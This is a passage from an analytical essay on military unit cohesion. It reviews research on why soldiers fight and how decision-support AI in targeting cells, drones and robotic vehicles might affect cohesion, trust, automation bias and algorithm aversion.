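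His point about losses is a serious problem for any theory that depends on long friendship, but less of a problem if soldiers can bond in days. The psychiatrists Roy Grinker and John Spiegel wrote in 1945 that a shared threat made friends of men who would never have got on at home, and that differences of religion, class and region became much less divisive in a combat crew. If so, a replacement could have become part of a German squad soon after arriving, although a squad that lost most of its members every few months would still have had few people left to pass on its habits.

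MacCoun and his co-author at RAND take Grinker and Spiegel's observation to mean that affection between soldiers is partly a result of combat and need not be what makes them fight. Staff officers far from the front can't count on danger to bring them together.

The sociologist Charles Moskos, who interviewed American soldiers in Vietnam, described the group in combat as a rudimentary social contract in which soldiers look out for one another because each needs the others' help to survive. Moskos did not think this was enough by itself, and added what he called latent ideology, an underlying belief that one's society is worth fighting for. Soldiers may never mention this belief or even be aware of it. The idea is therefore hard to test, because a soldier who denies having any ideology still fits the theory.

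Close ties among peers can also work against the army. Wong and colleagues cite nearly 800 cases of "fragging", attacks by American soldiers on their superiors, between 1969 and 1972. A platoon whose members protect one another and hate their lieutenant has strong horizontal cohesion, and the lieutenant may be in danger because of it. Loyal peers may also cover up one another's crimes.

Moskos's contract would presumably take a milder form in a targeting cell, where analysts don't rely on each other to stay alive. But they do rely on each other to catch a mistaken identification before it reaches the commander, so each has a selfish reason to want careful colleagues.

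### The dispute over Iraq

Wong and colleagues asked Stouffer's question again in spring 2003, shortly after the invasion of Iraq. They interviewed more than 40 American troops and more than 30 Iraqi prisoners, and heard from over a dozen journalists who had travelled with American units.

Almost all the Iraqis said they had fought because they were afraid of what the ruling Baath Party would do to them if they didn't. The few ties they had were mostly with men of their own tribe or region. One platoon leader had nine soldiers out of an authorised 48 or more. Several prisoners said that if their officers had tried to make them fight, they would have killed the officers and surrendered anyway.

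The most frequent answer among the Americans was some version of "fighting for my buddies". Wong and colleagues concluded that social cohesion makes each soldier feel responsible for the others and frees each from constant worry about their own safety. One driver said he could watch the road because his friend Taylor was watching everywhere else.

Wong and colleagues present the Iraqi army as a case study of what happens without social cohesion and leadership. It is not a clean test, because the Iraqis also faced a much better-equipped enemy, and one of their officers had no map, no plan and no contact with his headquarters. A close-knit platoon might have surrendered in that position too. The American soldiers' answers are hard to compare with Stouffer's 14 percent, because Wong and colleagues don't report how many soldiers mentioned their buddies.

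The driver's story is also ambiguous. Taylor was a close friend who gave him bear hugs, and Wong and colleagues insist that soldiers meant more than confidence in a colleague's competence. But the driver could concentrate because Taylor kept a good lookout, and a competent stranger could have done that too.

The journalists may be the most informative part of the study. Although they had no part in the units' mission, most of them became attached to the soldiers through shared danger and long hours together. One joined a dangerous drive into Baghdad because staying behind would have felt like abandoning the soldiers. Some also said they had made friends partly to stay safe, which is the motive Moskos described.

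MacCoun, Elizabeth Kier and Aaron Belkin replied in 2006 that Wong and colleagues had not shown that social cohesion caused anything. In their reading of earlier research, commitment to the task correlates with good performance, whereas liking one another has no reliable relationship with it and can produce damaging cliques. Wong answered that the critics had attacked a straw man by treating the monograph, which asked what motivates soldiers to keep going despite the danger, as a claim about how well units fight. *Scholars Debate Combat Motivation Of U.S. Soldiers* (2006) summarises the exchange and comes from the Palm Center, the think tank that Belkin directed.

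Wong's answer is only partly convincing. Motivation and performance are different, and a frightened but devoted squad may hold its ground and shoot badly. But the monograph also said that the US Army is the best in the world partly because its soldiers trust each other, and it advised opponents of the ban on gay service to stop questioning the link between cohesion and combat performance. Those are claims about performance, and 40 interviews can't support them. According to RAND, Wong's own 1992 study found that cohesion did not predict how units performed in simulated battles at the army's desert training centre.

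The critics also went beyond their evidence if they meant to explain why soldiers risk their lives. A correlation with test scores or exercise results doesn't measure soldiers' motives. The soldiers' own accounts are evidence of those motives, though imperfect.

Wong and colleagues found a motive that Stouffer had not. Many Americans said they were fighting to free the Iraqi people, and for many of them this motive emerged after they had met cheering civilians. The interviews took place before the long occupation, so the motive may not have lasted. More recent work has moved further from treating the group as the starting point. *The Call to Arms* (2026) examines Israeli reservists in the war that began in October 2023, using self-determination theory, a psychological theory about what makes people act willingly. The theory treats closeness to others as a basic need, alongside competence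 and some control over one's own actions, so comrades are one source of motivation among several. A reservist called up from a civilian job and family also has other loyalties that a conscript in barracks may not.

### Do cohesive units perform better?

On average they do, but the size of the relationship varies a lot between studies, and part of it runs in the reverse direction. The best evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies and usually report a correlation. A correlation is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one that goes along with the other.

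RAND covers five meta-analyses up to 2009, all of which found a reliable positive relationship between cohesion and performance. Brian Mullen and Carolyn Copper (1994) put the correlation with performance at 0.43 for task cohesion and 0.27 for social cohesion. Beal and colleagues (2003), who combined 64 studies, found lower correlations of 0.25 for task cohesion and 0.17 for social cohesion. Task cohesion is therefore associated with about 18 percent of the variation in performance on the higher estimate and about 6 percent on the lower. Leadership, training, equipment and luck explain much of the rest.

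Another of the meta-analyses, from 1999, used only military studies and found that cohesion had a correlation of 0.40 with group performance and 0.20 with individual performance. One would expect this difference if cohesion mainly helps people work together. Beal and colleagues found a similar pattern, with stronger correlations for tasks that need close coordination. Most of the military research was done outside combat, though some of it used demanding field exercises.

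The claim that only task cohesion has an effect rests mostly on Mullen and Copper. In the studies that measured existing groups, the effect of social cohesion disappeared when they held task cohesion constant, while the effect of task cohesion remained when they held social cohesion constant. But most of their studies were older than the distinction, so two raters had to judge afterwards which kind each study had measured. In the experiments that Mullen and Copper examined, neither kind had a significant effect of its own. Beal and colleagues thought that each kind contributes independently, but RAND replies that their method could not have shown this. The evidence favours task cohesion, but the gap between 0.25 and 0.17 is too small to justify dismissing social cohesion.

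A deeper problem with all these correlations is that success makes people feel close, while a crew that loses an exercise starts looking for someone to blame. To find out which comes first, researchers can measure cohesion and performance twice and check whether early cohesion predicts later performance better than early performance predicts later cohesion. Mullen and Copper looked at seven such comparisons, and in at least some of them performance had the stronger influence.

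The correlation between cohesion and performance can depend heavily on when each is measured. In a 1975 study, Bakeman and Helmreich found a correlation of 0.73 when they measured social cohesion and performance at the same late point, but only 0.13 between early cohesion and later performance. A later meta-analysis used the 0.73 figure, which RAND thinks probably reflects the effect of performance on cohesion.

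The same caution applies to targeting cells. If a cell does well in an exercise with new software and its members then report that they work closely together, their closeness may result from the good score. A researcher would need to measure the cell's cohesion before the exercise, and preferably before the software arrives.

### Friendship or drill

The British sociologist Anthony King doubts that personal bonds explain why small units fight well. *Broadening the Perspective on Military Cohesion* (King, 2021) restates an argument that he began in 2006 and developed in his book *The Combat Soldier* (2013). In his view, Western infantry squads and platoons generally fought well in Iraq and Afghanistan mainly because of training and drills, which professional soldiers repeat until they can carry out complicated movements together under fire. The conscript armies of the twentieth century often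 lacked such training, and made up for it with appeals to patriotism, masculine honour and sometimes race. King describes professionals as comrades because they share expertise, whereas conscripts tended to be buddies.

Guy Siebold, an American military researcher, disputed King's account in 2007, and *The Combat Soldier* grew out of their exchange. They resumed it in *Combat, Cohesion, and Controversy*, a review essay on the book. In what Siebold calls the standard model, soldiers have bonds with their peers, their leaders, their organisation and the wider institution, and each bond has an emotional side and a practical one. He puts trust and the capacity for teamwork at the centre, both of which soldiers build through hard training. "Mere friendship or comradeship is not the essence of cohesion," he wrote.

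King and Siebold agree that training matters and that liking is not enough, but they define cohesion differently. Siebold uses the word for the relationships between soldiers, while King uses it for combat performance itself and treats personal bonds as separate, though crucial to motivation. King's definition suits a study of how platoons clear buildings. It is less useful for studying whether better relationships lead to better performance, because it makes any unit that fights well cohesive by definition. Siebold's usage is better for examining how software affects a staff, since the software may improve the cell's output while its members grow apart.

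An Army Research Institute study that Siebold and Lindsay reported in 2000 offers some support for the view that soldiers don't have to be alike. It covered 955 soldiers in 60 light infantry platoons at American training centres. A platoon's racial mix had almost no relationship with how cohesive its soldiers felt, and none with ratings of how well it performed its missions. The quality of leadership and other conditions inside the unit seemed to matter much more.

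King's evidence also has limits. Professional armies differ from conscript ones in pay, age, selection and equipment as well as in drill, and King himself says patriotism helps explain why American troops generally outperformed their allies. Ilmari Käihkö objects that the whole debate is about Western armies. In Käihkö's research on Charles Taylor's forces in Liberia, ordinary soldiers got too little from the regime to have a reason to risk their lives, while elite units got so much that they didn't want to. King takes this as support for the existing theories, because it suggests that money rarely makes up for a lack of training, political belief and group loyalty.

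### Swift trust in improvised units

Ben-Shalom, Lehrer and Ben-Ari (2005) studied 130 Israeli combat soldiers who served during the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. Commanders often split regular units and combined the parts into what the researchers call "instant units", which formed for a mission and dispersed afterwards. Although their members changed constantly, these units seemed to work highly effectively.

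Ben-Shalom and colleagues explain this with swift trust, a working trust that forms quickly among people who barely know one another and rests on roles and competence. Roderick Kramer, who reviewed the research in 1999, described several ways it can arise. If a stranger joins a targeting cell for a week, the others may trust the newcomer because they belong to the same service, because the newcomer has a certificate in estimating civilian harm, or because they all follow the same vetting rules.

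Swift trust fits several facts that primary-group theory explains poorly. Aircraft carriers perform extremely well despite very high crew turnover. Armies have also tried to build cohesion by keeping soldiers in the same unit for as long as possible, but RAND judges those policies ineffective. Wong and colleagues had defended one of them, a plan to keep the soldiers of an American brigade together for 36 months, by arguing that bonds take weeks or months to form. They may well be right about how long affection takes to form but still overestimate how much of it a mission needs.

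The Israeli study doesn't show that lasting groups are unnecessary. Its statement that instant units "seemed to work highly effectively" is a judgement, and a real test would have compared them with intact units on similar missions. The soldiers also came from one army, so strangers could assume a good deal about one another's training. Swift trust probably depends on that common background, and strangers might cooperate less easily if a military stopped maintaining it.

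Trust based on membership also tends not to extend to people outside the group. Van den Berg (2009) compared Dutch and other NATO personnel at home and in Afghanistan. Dutch soldiers under a high threat of death identified more strongly with their own army than those under less threat did. They were also less willing to work with allied Turkish troops and thought worse of the local population.

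## How decision-support AI could strengthen or weaken cohesion

No published study appears to have measured cohesion in a military unit before and after it received decision-support AI. Neubauer, Lakhmani and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Cohesion in Human-Autonomy Teams*, wrote that nobody had explored cohesion in teams that combine people with autonomous systems. Galetta, De Simone and Franco (2026), in *The Impact of AI on Decision-Making in High-Stakes Environments*, sorted 388 academic, military and institutional sources into nine themes, none of which was cohesion. Their search terms included trust in automation but not cohesion, so they could have missed a few studies, though probably not a large literature. Armies may also hold unpublished results.

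The available evidence therefore comes from neighbouring subjects, mainly robotic vehicles, drones and aircraft cockpits.

### Crews with robotic vehicles

In *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (2020), Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory and the West Point military academy came closest to measuring AI's effect on cohesion. Their final data cover 24 cadets in 12 pairs. In each pair, one cadet drove a simulated robotic vehicle and the other operated its gun, while a retired Army gunnery expert played their commander. The vehicle could drive itself, help find targets and keep the gun aimed at them, but a cadet decided whether to fire. The cadets spent about 55 minutes with the system, including five minutes of training.

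The cadets' confidence in the team rose between the practice run and the exercises. Average ratings of readiness, confidence and trust were mostly between 5.3 and 5.8 out of 7, though trust in the automated gun was only about 4.5. Schaefer and colleagues took correlations between questionnaire answers as a sign that the crews were cohesive. But they calculated these correlations separately for drivers and gunners, so the results mainly show that cadets who were confident in the vehicle also tended to be confident in the team. Optimistic cadets who felt no bond with their crewmates could produce the same pattern. The study also had no comparison group of crews without the automation.

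The title of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's 2020 press release, *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another*, overstates the findings. The participants were cadets, and the researchers did not measure whether the AI trusted them.

Soldiers who used real vehicles were much less impressed. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) studied a platoon at Fort Carson, Colorado. The crews rated the robots below the neutral point for intelligence, safety, trustworthiness and autonomy, and did many tasks by hand. Two of the four crews still scored more than 680 out of 700 in live-fire exercises, so a crew can evidently shoot well with a machine it distrusts. The gunners also thought poorly of the self-driving function, although they had not used it. Brewer and colleagues suspect they picked up this opinion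 from the drivers.

A bad tool may even bring people together. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) describes experiments in which an AI voice interrupted human teams as they worked. When the AI was unhelpful and sounded robotic, the teams shut it out, and their choice of pronouns suggested strong cohesion. An unhelpful AI that sounded human was harder to exclude, and it disrupted cohesion. So if a staff reports closer bonds after new software arrives, the reason may be a shared dislike of the software.

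### Five arguments

There are at least five arguments about how decision-support AI will affect cohesion. The table gives their premises, with the best type of evidence for each in brackets.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller staffs | Software lets fewer people do the same work (field reports). People who share less work know one another less (inference, with some measurement in cockpits). People in small groups know one another better (inference). | Cohesion in the targeting cell may fall or rise |
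| Separation | Software cuts off those who choose targets from those who strike (field reports). Troops trust people less when those people are far from the danger (a disputed survey). | Bonds between staffs and front-line units weaken |
| Interference | A live picture lets senior officers follow squads (field reports). Officers who can follow a squad will start directing it (inference). Soldiers trust their leaders less when a distant officer overrules them (inference). | Vertical cohesion weakens |
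| Strangers | A live picture gives strangers the same information (field reports). Strangers can cooperate on the basis of roles and competence (field study and survey). | Improvised units work well sooner |
| Experience | Machine advice replaces judgement that sergeants and junior officers used to supply (inference). Their standing depends on that judgement (inference). | The leaders closest to the troops lose authority |

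### Smaller staffs

A commander can use the time that targeting software saves to cut staff or to produce more targets. Maven's 20-person targeting cell is the usual example of a staff that software has shrunk, but Israel put about 300 soldiers in its "target factory", so smaller staffs are not inevitable.

Comparing 20 people with the 2,000 of 2003 also exaggerates any gain in closeness. Twenty people can all know each other because they form only 190 pairs. The 2,000 formed almost two million pairs, but nobody needed to know all the others. They presumably worked in much smaller sections, which may have been just as close as the modern cell.

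There is better evidence on how decision-support software affects how much colleagues talk. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, describes NASA cockpit experiments in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Some flight crews had an electronic checklist that suggested decisions, and others had a paper one. When the suggestions were wrong, the crews with the electronic checklist tended to follow them, and they talked to each other less before deciding than the paper crews did. Software can therefore reduce conversation even between people who sit side by side, as pilots do. However, the experiments did not measure attachment, and Hay warns that nobody knows the full effect on Army units in combat.

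Modern War Institute's *Want Combat-Ready Units?* similarly treats time together as a requirement for cohesion in its discussion of barracks life, where soldiers now have more privacy and eat and train together less. But policies that kept soldiers in the same unit for longer had disappointing results, which is a reason to doubt that more time together is always better.

### Distance from the danger

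The best-known evidence on separation concerns drones. In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) defend their survey of about 450 American air controllers, who direct strikes from the ground, and observers, who help them. They ran it from 2014 to early 2015. When the enemy was close and the risk of hitting friendly troops was high, almost 90 percent of respondents preferred an aircraft with a pilot on board.

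Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use one. They report that respondents wanted pilots with "skin in the game". MPR News' *Op-ed pick* (2014) quotes two writers with a similar view, who appreciated the work of drone teams but "never once prayed that they be brave".

Personal acquaintance does not explain the preference for piloted aircraft over drones, because respondents had rarely met either crew. Before a strike, they had met the crew of a piloted aircraft face to face only 12 percent of the time on average, and a drone crew 6 percent of the time. Those with more contact with drone crews viewed drones somewhat more favourably, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

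Drone operators objected strongly. In *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*, Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018) argue that controllers choose whichever aircraft suits the target. The Reaper drone can circle for hours and fire a small missile at one person in an alley, whereas a fighter's bomb would also kill friendly troops. In the battle for Sirte in Libya, more than 70 percent of Reaper strikes were "danger close", meaning near enough to injure friendly forces, and some landed within 25 metres of them.

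Their objections to the sample are also serious. Macdonald and Schneider found respondents through other respondents, so a few circles of friends may have had too much weight. The observers were not certified to direct strikes. Roughly half of the Marine controllers were aircrew from piloted aircraft, so they had an obvious reason to prefer piloted aircraft.

The combat record shows that controllers were willing to use drones close to their own troops, which meets Macdonald and Schneider's definition of trust. It does not show which aircraft they would have chosen if every type had always been available. Anderson and colleagues also have a stake in the reputation of drone crews. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, offers the more technical explanation that a drone's camera gives its crew a narrow "soda straw" view of the fight, which better drones could fix. If so, the survey mostly measured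 worries about competence, and shared danger matters less than the respondents' language suggests.

A drone crew speaks to the controller by radio, but a targeting cell that sends coordinates through software may speak to nobody. Gun crews seldom knew the targeting staff even before the software arrived, so they stand to lose mostly a familiar voice, and perhaps the chance to ask questions.

### The live picture and mission command

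In mission command, commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how. For example, a captain tells a lieutenant to stop the enemy from using a bridge, and the lieutenant decides where to put the machine guns. Galetta and colleagues list mutual trust between commanders and soldiers as one of the things that made it work.

*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* suggests that mission command arose partly because troops could act faster than distant leaders could direct them. A live picture of the battlefield lets leaders direct troops faster, which removes one reason to delegate. The article quotes a prediction from the 1990s that mission command "will have died with the last non-digital company command". Mission command is still US Army doctrine, so the prediction was at least premature, although doctrine is poor evidence of how often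 colonels interfere in their subordinates' decisions.

Decision-support AI could instead help junior commanders act more independently. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* argues that AI can condense battlefield information while preserving the autonomy of front-line commanders. A lieutenant who can see what the colonel sees needs fewer instructions. King, in *AI, Automation, and War*, expects AI to let commanders see the battlefield in far greater depth but not to replace them. AI could plausibly either increase or reduce interference by senior officers, probably depending on who has access to the live picture and whether those officers can restrain themselves. Researchers could test this by counting how often senior officers bypass the commanders in between, with and without a live picture.

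Commanders can also interfere only as far as their attention allows. A brigade may have around a hundred squads, too many for its commander to direct. The commander would probably intervene in the few fights that look most dangerous, where a squad most needs to trust its own leaders. Former leaders of Israel's Unit 8200 complained instead that junior analysts could no longer take a warning straight to the top. Senior officers who use such software might therefore see more of their subordinates but hear less from them.

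### Cooperation between strangers

The claim that decision-support AI could speed up cooperation has better support. Controllers and aircrews already carry out lethal strikes together, usually without having met, and Israel's improvised units seemed to work together on the basis of swift trust. A shared picture of the battlefield should make this kind of cooperation easier. RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* credits Ukraine's Delta system with sharply improving troops' awareness of the battlefield. Infantry who arrive in a new sector can see where the neighbouring unit is before they know anyone in it.

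The cadets in the robotic-vehicle study also became confident in their teams within an hour, but they already had a lot in common, since they all attended the same academy and took the same psychology course.

Cooperation that depends on software may fail when the software does. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) says that trust among people grows through shared experience and training, and that trust in teams that include AI is more fragile because it also depends on the system's reliability and transparency. If jamming cuts the network, units that have trained together can guess what the others will do, while units that knew each other only as symbols on a map have much less basis for guessing.

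### The standing of sergeants and junior officers

Soldiers follow a good sergeant partly because the sergeant has often been right. If a tablet gives a new recruit the same answers the sergeant would, the sergeant may lose some authority. There is little direct evidence for this. *Drone Pilots*, a study of US Air Force drone personnel, builds on research showing that new technologies can disrupt status hierarchies at work, but applying that finding to sergeants and decision-support AI is an inference.

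Decision-support AI could weaken cohesion if younger and older soldiers trust it differently. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) surveyed nearly 100 officers at American war colleges and nearly 500 officer cadets about hypothetical AI-enhanced military technologies. The cadets trusted the technologies more than the officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate ones, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. A new lieutenant might therefore side with the software against an experienced sergeant. However, neither group is representative of the US military, and cadets who trust a hypothetical system in a survey may still hesitate to contradict a sergeant in practice.

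The loss is probably greater in a targeting cell than in a rifle squad. An analyst whose reputation depends on spotting missile launchers in photographs competes directly with an image classifier. A sergeant also trains the squad, enforces standards and looks after people, and Maven does none of these. Experience may become more valuable if it includes knowing when the software is wrong. The Fort Carson gunners apparently accepted the drivers' assessment of the self-driving function, which suggests that soldiers still rely on each other to judge a machine.

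### How the theory of cohesion changes the verdict

If affection holds units together, the main risks are smaller staffs and separation, because both reduce the time people spend together. The software would do little harm to a squad whose members still live and eat together, however much it changed their work.

If competence and shared tasks hold units together, a tool that changes tasks matters more than one that changes friendships. The cockpit experiments are then the most worrying evidence, because the crews stayed together but shared less of the decision-making. The loss of sergeants' expertise also matters more, and separation matters less as long as each side does its job well. The correlations between cohesion and performance slightly favour this view.

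Moskos argued that soldiers look after one another out of self-interest. If he is right, an analyst who comes to believe that the software will catch any mistakes has less reason to care whether colleagues work carefully.

### A platoon leader contradicts the system

Suppose an infantry company is advancing with autonomous vehicles, like the 2028 company in the opening of *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025). Its decision-support system marks a farmhouse as an enemy position and recommends artillery. The lieutenant leading the nearest platoon radios that she can see the farmhouse and no enemy is there.

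The captain commanding the company should ask how old the system's information is and how much of the building the lieutenant can see. A drone may have filmed armed men who left an hour ago, or the lieutenant may be looking at an outside wall while the men are in the cellar. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) proposes judging such systems by whether they fit the actual environment well enough to support sound judgement, and the captain has to make that assessment quickly. If there is time, a second drone flight may settle the question.

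If there isn't, the captain has to weigh one source against the other. Suppose 80 of every 100 such alerts are correct. When the enemy is present, this lieutenant misses them 20 percent of the time, so she would wrongly report 16 of those 80 buildings as clear. She correctly reports 95 percent of clear buildings, or 19 of the other 20. Of her 35 all-clear reports, 16 would be wrong, so her report lowers the chance that the enemy is in the farmhouse from 80 percent to about 46 percent. If she missed the enemy only 5 percent of the time, the chance would fall to about 17 percent. These figures are invented and assume that her errors are independent of the system's, but they show how much depends on the quality of her reports.

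A captain who has worked with the lieutenant for a year has a rough idea of that quality, while one who took over the company this morning knows only her rank and training. Familiarity helps here even if the two dislike each other.

The captain is also under pressure from above, because the battalion commander can see the same symbol and may ask why the guns haven't fired. The captain also has a selfish reason to fire because, as Hay points out, officers who follow their own judgement and are wrong may look reckless, while those who followed the software can say they used the most advanced tool available.

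If the captain fires without consulting the lieutenant and the farmhouse turns out to be empty, she may conclude that her reports don't matter. Next time she might report late, or just repeat what the screen shows, and the captain would lose the only independent check on the system. If the captain waits and the enemy is there, her platoon may take casualties. The captain can't avoid that risk, but can ask what she sees and explain the decision. This takes a few seconds on the radio and gives her some reason to keep reporting honestly, even when the captain overrules her.

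## Trust in the machine and reliance on its advice

A captain who asks a lieutenant whether a farmhouse is empty needs her to observe and judge well, to be honest even when the truth is unwelcome, and to care about the people the shells might hit. Trusting a comrade therefore includes believing in her goodwill, while trusting a tool means only expecting it to work. Software has no goodwill, although the people who built it or ordered its use may have it to varying degrees.

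Reliance means acting on a system's advice, whether or not one trusts the system. An officer may have a low opinion of the software but follow it because the commander expects it, or admire it but still call a colleague before approving a strike. Surveys mostly measure trust and experiments mostly measure reliance, so a survey in which soldiers say they distrust AI is weak evidence that they would overrule it.

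In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) distinguish trust, which grows out of knowledge and shared experience, from confidence, which rests on rules, testing and known standards. In these terms, a sergeant trusts a rifleman after a year together, but has confidence in a parachute that a stranger packed and somebody else inspected. Such confidence resembles the swift trust that lets strangers work together based on roles and certificates. Confidence is only as well founded as the testing behind it, which soldiers rarely see.

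### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, as when an analyst approves a strike on a bakery because the software has marked it as a weapons store. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the software gave no alert. A duty officer might overlook a truck plainly visible on the video because the software has not highlighted it.

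Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice that one would or should accept from a person. The table shows how the two relate to the quality of the advice.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct use | Possible algorithm aversion |
| The advice is wrong | Possible automation bias | Correct rejection |

A single wrong decision doesn't prove that someone relies too much or too little on a system's advice. If a system is right 95 times out of 100 and its user has no way to check, the user does best to follow it every time, and will be wrong five times without being biased. Someone who turns down good advice may also have had decent evidence for doing so. To measure either tendency, researchers have to know the right answer and what the participant could see.

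Better software may make automation bias worse, because users of a very good system get little practice at catching its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) lists automation bias among the ways decision support can degrade human judgement. Many lawyers and ethicists share this worry, but Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that they often assume the bias without evidence and overlook research suggesting that people are reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high.

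### Iran Air 655

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

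The case suggests that a human check does not always make an automated system safer. The passengers would probably have lived if the crew had believed their equipment.

The crew may not have been averse to the machine. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's data showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner does after take-off, while men in the control room reported that it was descending. The investigators thought that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part. A sailor who misreads a display has not rejected it, since he believes he is reporting what it shows. More trust in the system would not have helped him, but a clearer display or a colleague rereading the numbers aloud might have.

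The captain also depended heavily on what his crew told him, so trust between comrades helped the mistake at a console lead to the decision to fire. A control room normally depends on that trust, because a captain can't check every screen himself during a fight.

Fifteen years later, soldiers made the opposite mistake and trusted the machine too much. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. Human errors also contributed, and established practice in the units favoured the automated settings. We can't tell from a few well-known accidents which mistake is more common, but they show that neither "trust the machine less" nor "trust the machine more" is a good general rule.

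### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on this subject, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings, the wing tips and the tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones in which they had seven or ten seconds to look and part of the aircraft was hidden.

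In most rounds, an adviser then offered an answer, and the participant could switch to it. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested and trained or was still in training, and whether its answer was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. A human analyst persuaded people most often when the description mentioned extensive testing and training, but an AI persuaded them more often when the adviser was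 still in training.

The curve shows who relies on AI more, but not who relies on it too much, because the switching rates combine right and wrong advice. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept a well-tested adviser's answer. The people with the most background in AI may have been well calibrated, as the theory predicts, or simply unwilling to change their answers.

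In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers less often than the civilians did. They switched almost twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in training, but whether it was an AI or a person made no significant difference.

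The main result comes from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to find the right answer themselves. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, the civilians had a predicted 18.2 percent chance of following it, compared with 8.3 percent for the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. There are at least two other explanations. One is that the cadets had more reason to trust their own judgment, since they got 77 percent of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52 percent. Kahn and colleagues control for practice scores and still find a difference, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The other is that the civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft takes no technological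 knowledge, but the experiment tests how people respond to AI advice, and many people's experience of AI changed a great deal in those years.

Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit. Those who did were more enthusiastic about AI than the civilians and more worried about its dangers. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, whereas the civilians agreed.

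Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, with participants rejecting correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds. That figure is probably much too high. They write that they counted rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their total for the cadets is 516, almost the number of easier rounds with any AI advice (236 cadets playing five rounds each, with advice in 44 percent of them, makes about 519). With two possible answers and an AI that was right half the time, the AI should have contradicted the cadets in only about half of those rounds. The 229 cases of "aversion" among the cadets therefore seem to include many in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed.

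Even a real refusal to switch answers may reflect confidence in one's first answer rather than distrust of algorithms, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. The cadets were about as unmoved by advice from human analysts. The experiment could not detect errors of omission because participants had no chance to act in rounds without advice.

### Approving strikes with a replica targeting system

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants received information about a proposed strike from either the system or human intelligence officers, then decided whether to approve the strike.

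In a study Shereshevsky reports, participants were more willing to approve strikes recommended by human officers than by an AI system, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. This gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to the abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also led participants to evaluate the system's recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias in this setting, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limits.

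Neither summary gives the size of these effects. If a machine's involvement makes soldiers reject one extra strike in 50, it would matter little in practice, but if it makes them reject one in three, it would change how a targeting cell works. A commenter on Schneier's post, citing the paper's tables, said that vengefulness towards the adversary, conservative politics and being male were also associated with higher approval. If so, the software is only one of several things that affect whether a person approves.

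The comparison with human officers is a strength of the experiment because it separates reluctance to approve strikes from reluctance to trust a machine's advice. But it measures aversion to the machine only relative to human advice, which may be no safer. If soldiers approve too many strikes whether a person or a machine recommends them, the experiment could show no automation bias even though they approved many bad strikes. Preferring intelligence from human officers might also be reasonable if those officers are more accurate.

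More approval is not always an improvement either. An explanation can help a soldier see that a supposed weapons store is a bakery, but plausible details can also make a bad target seem well supported. Kahn and colleagues note that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that analysts and commanders must understand how a model arrived at both a target and its stated certainty, and should normally confirm the identification from other sources. It would help to know whether the added detail made the Israeli participants better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

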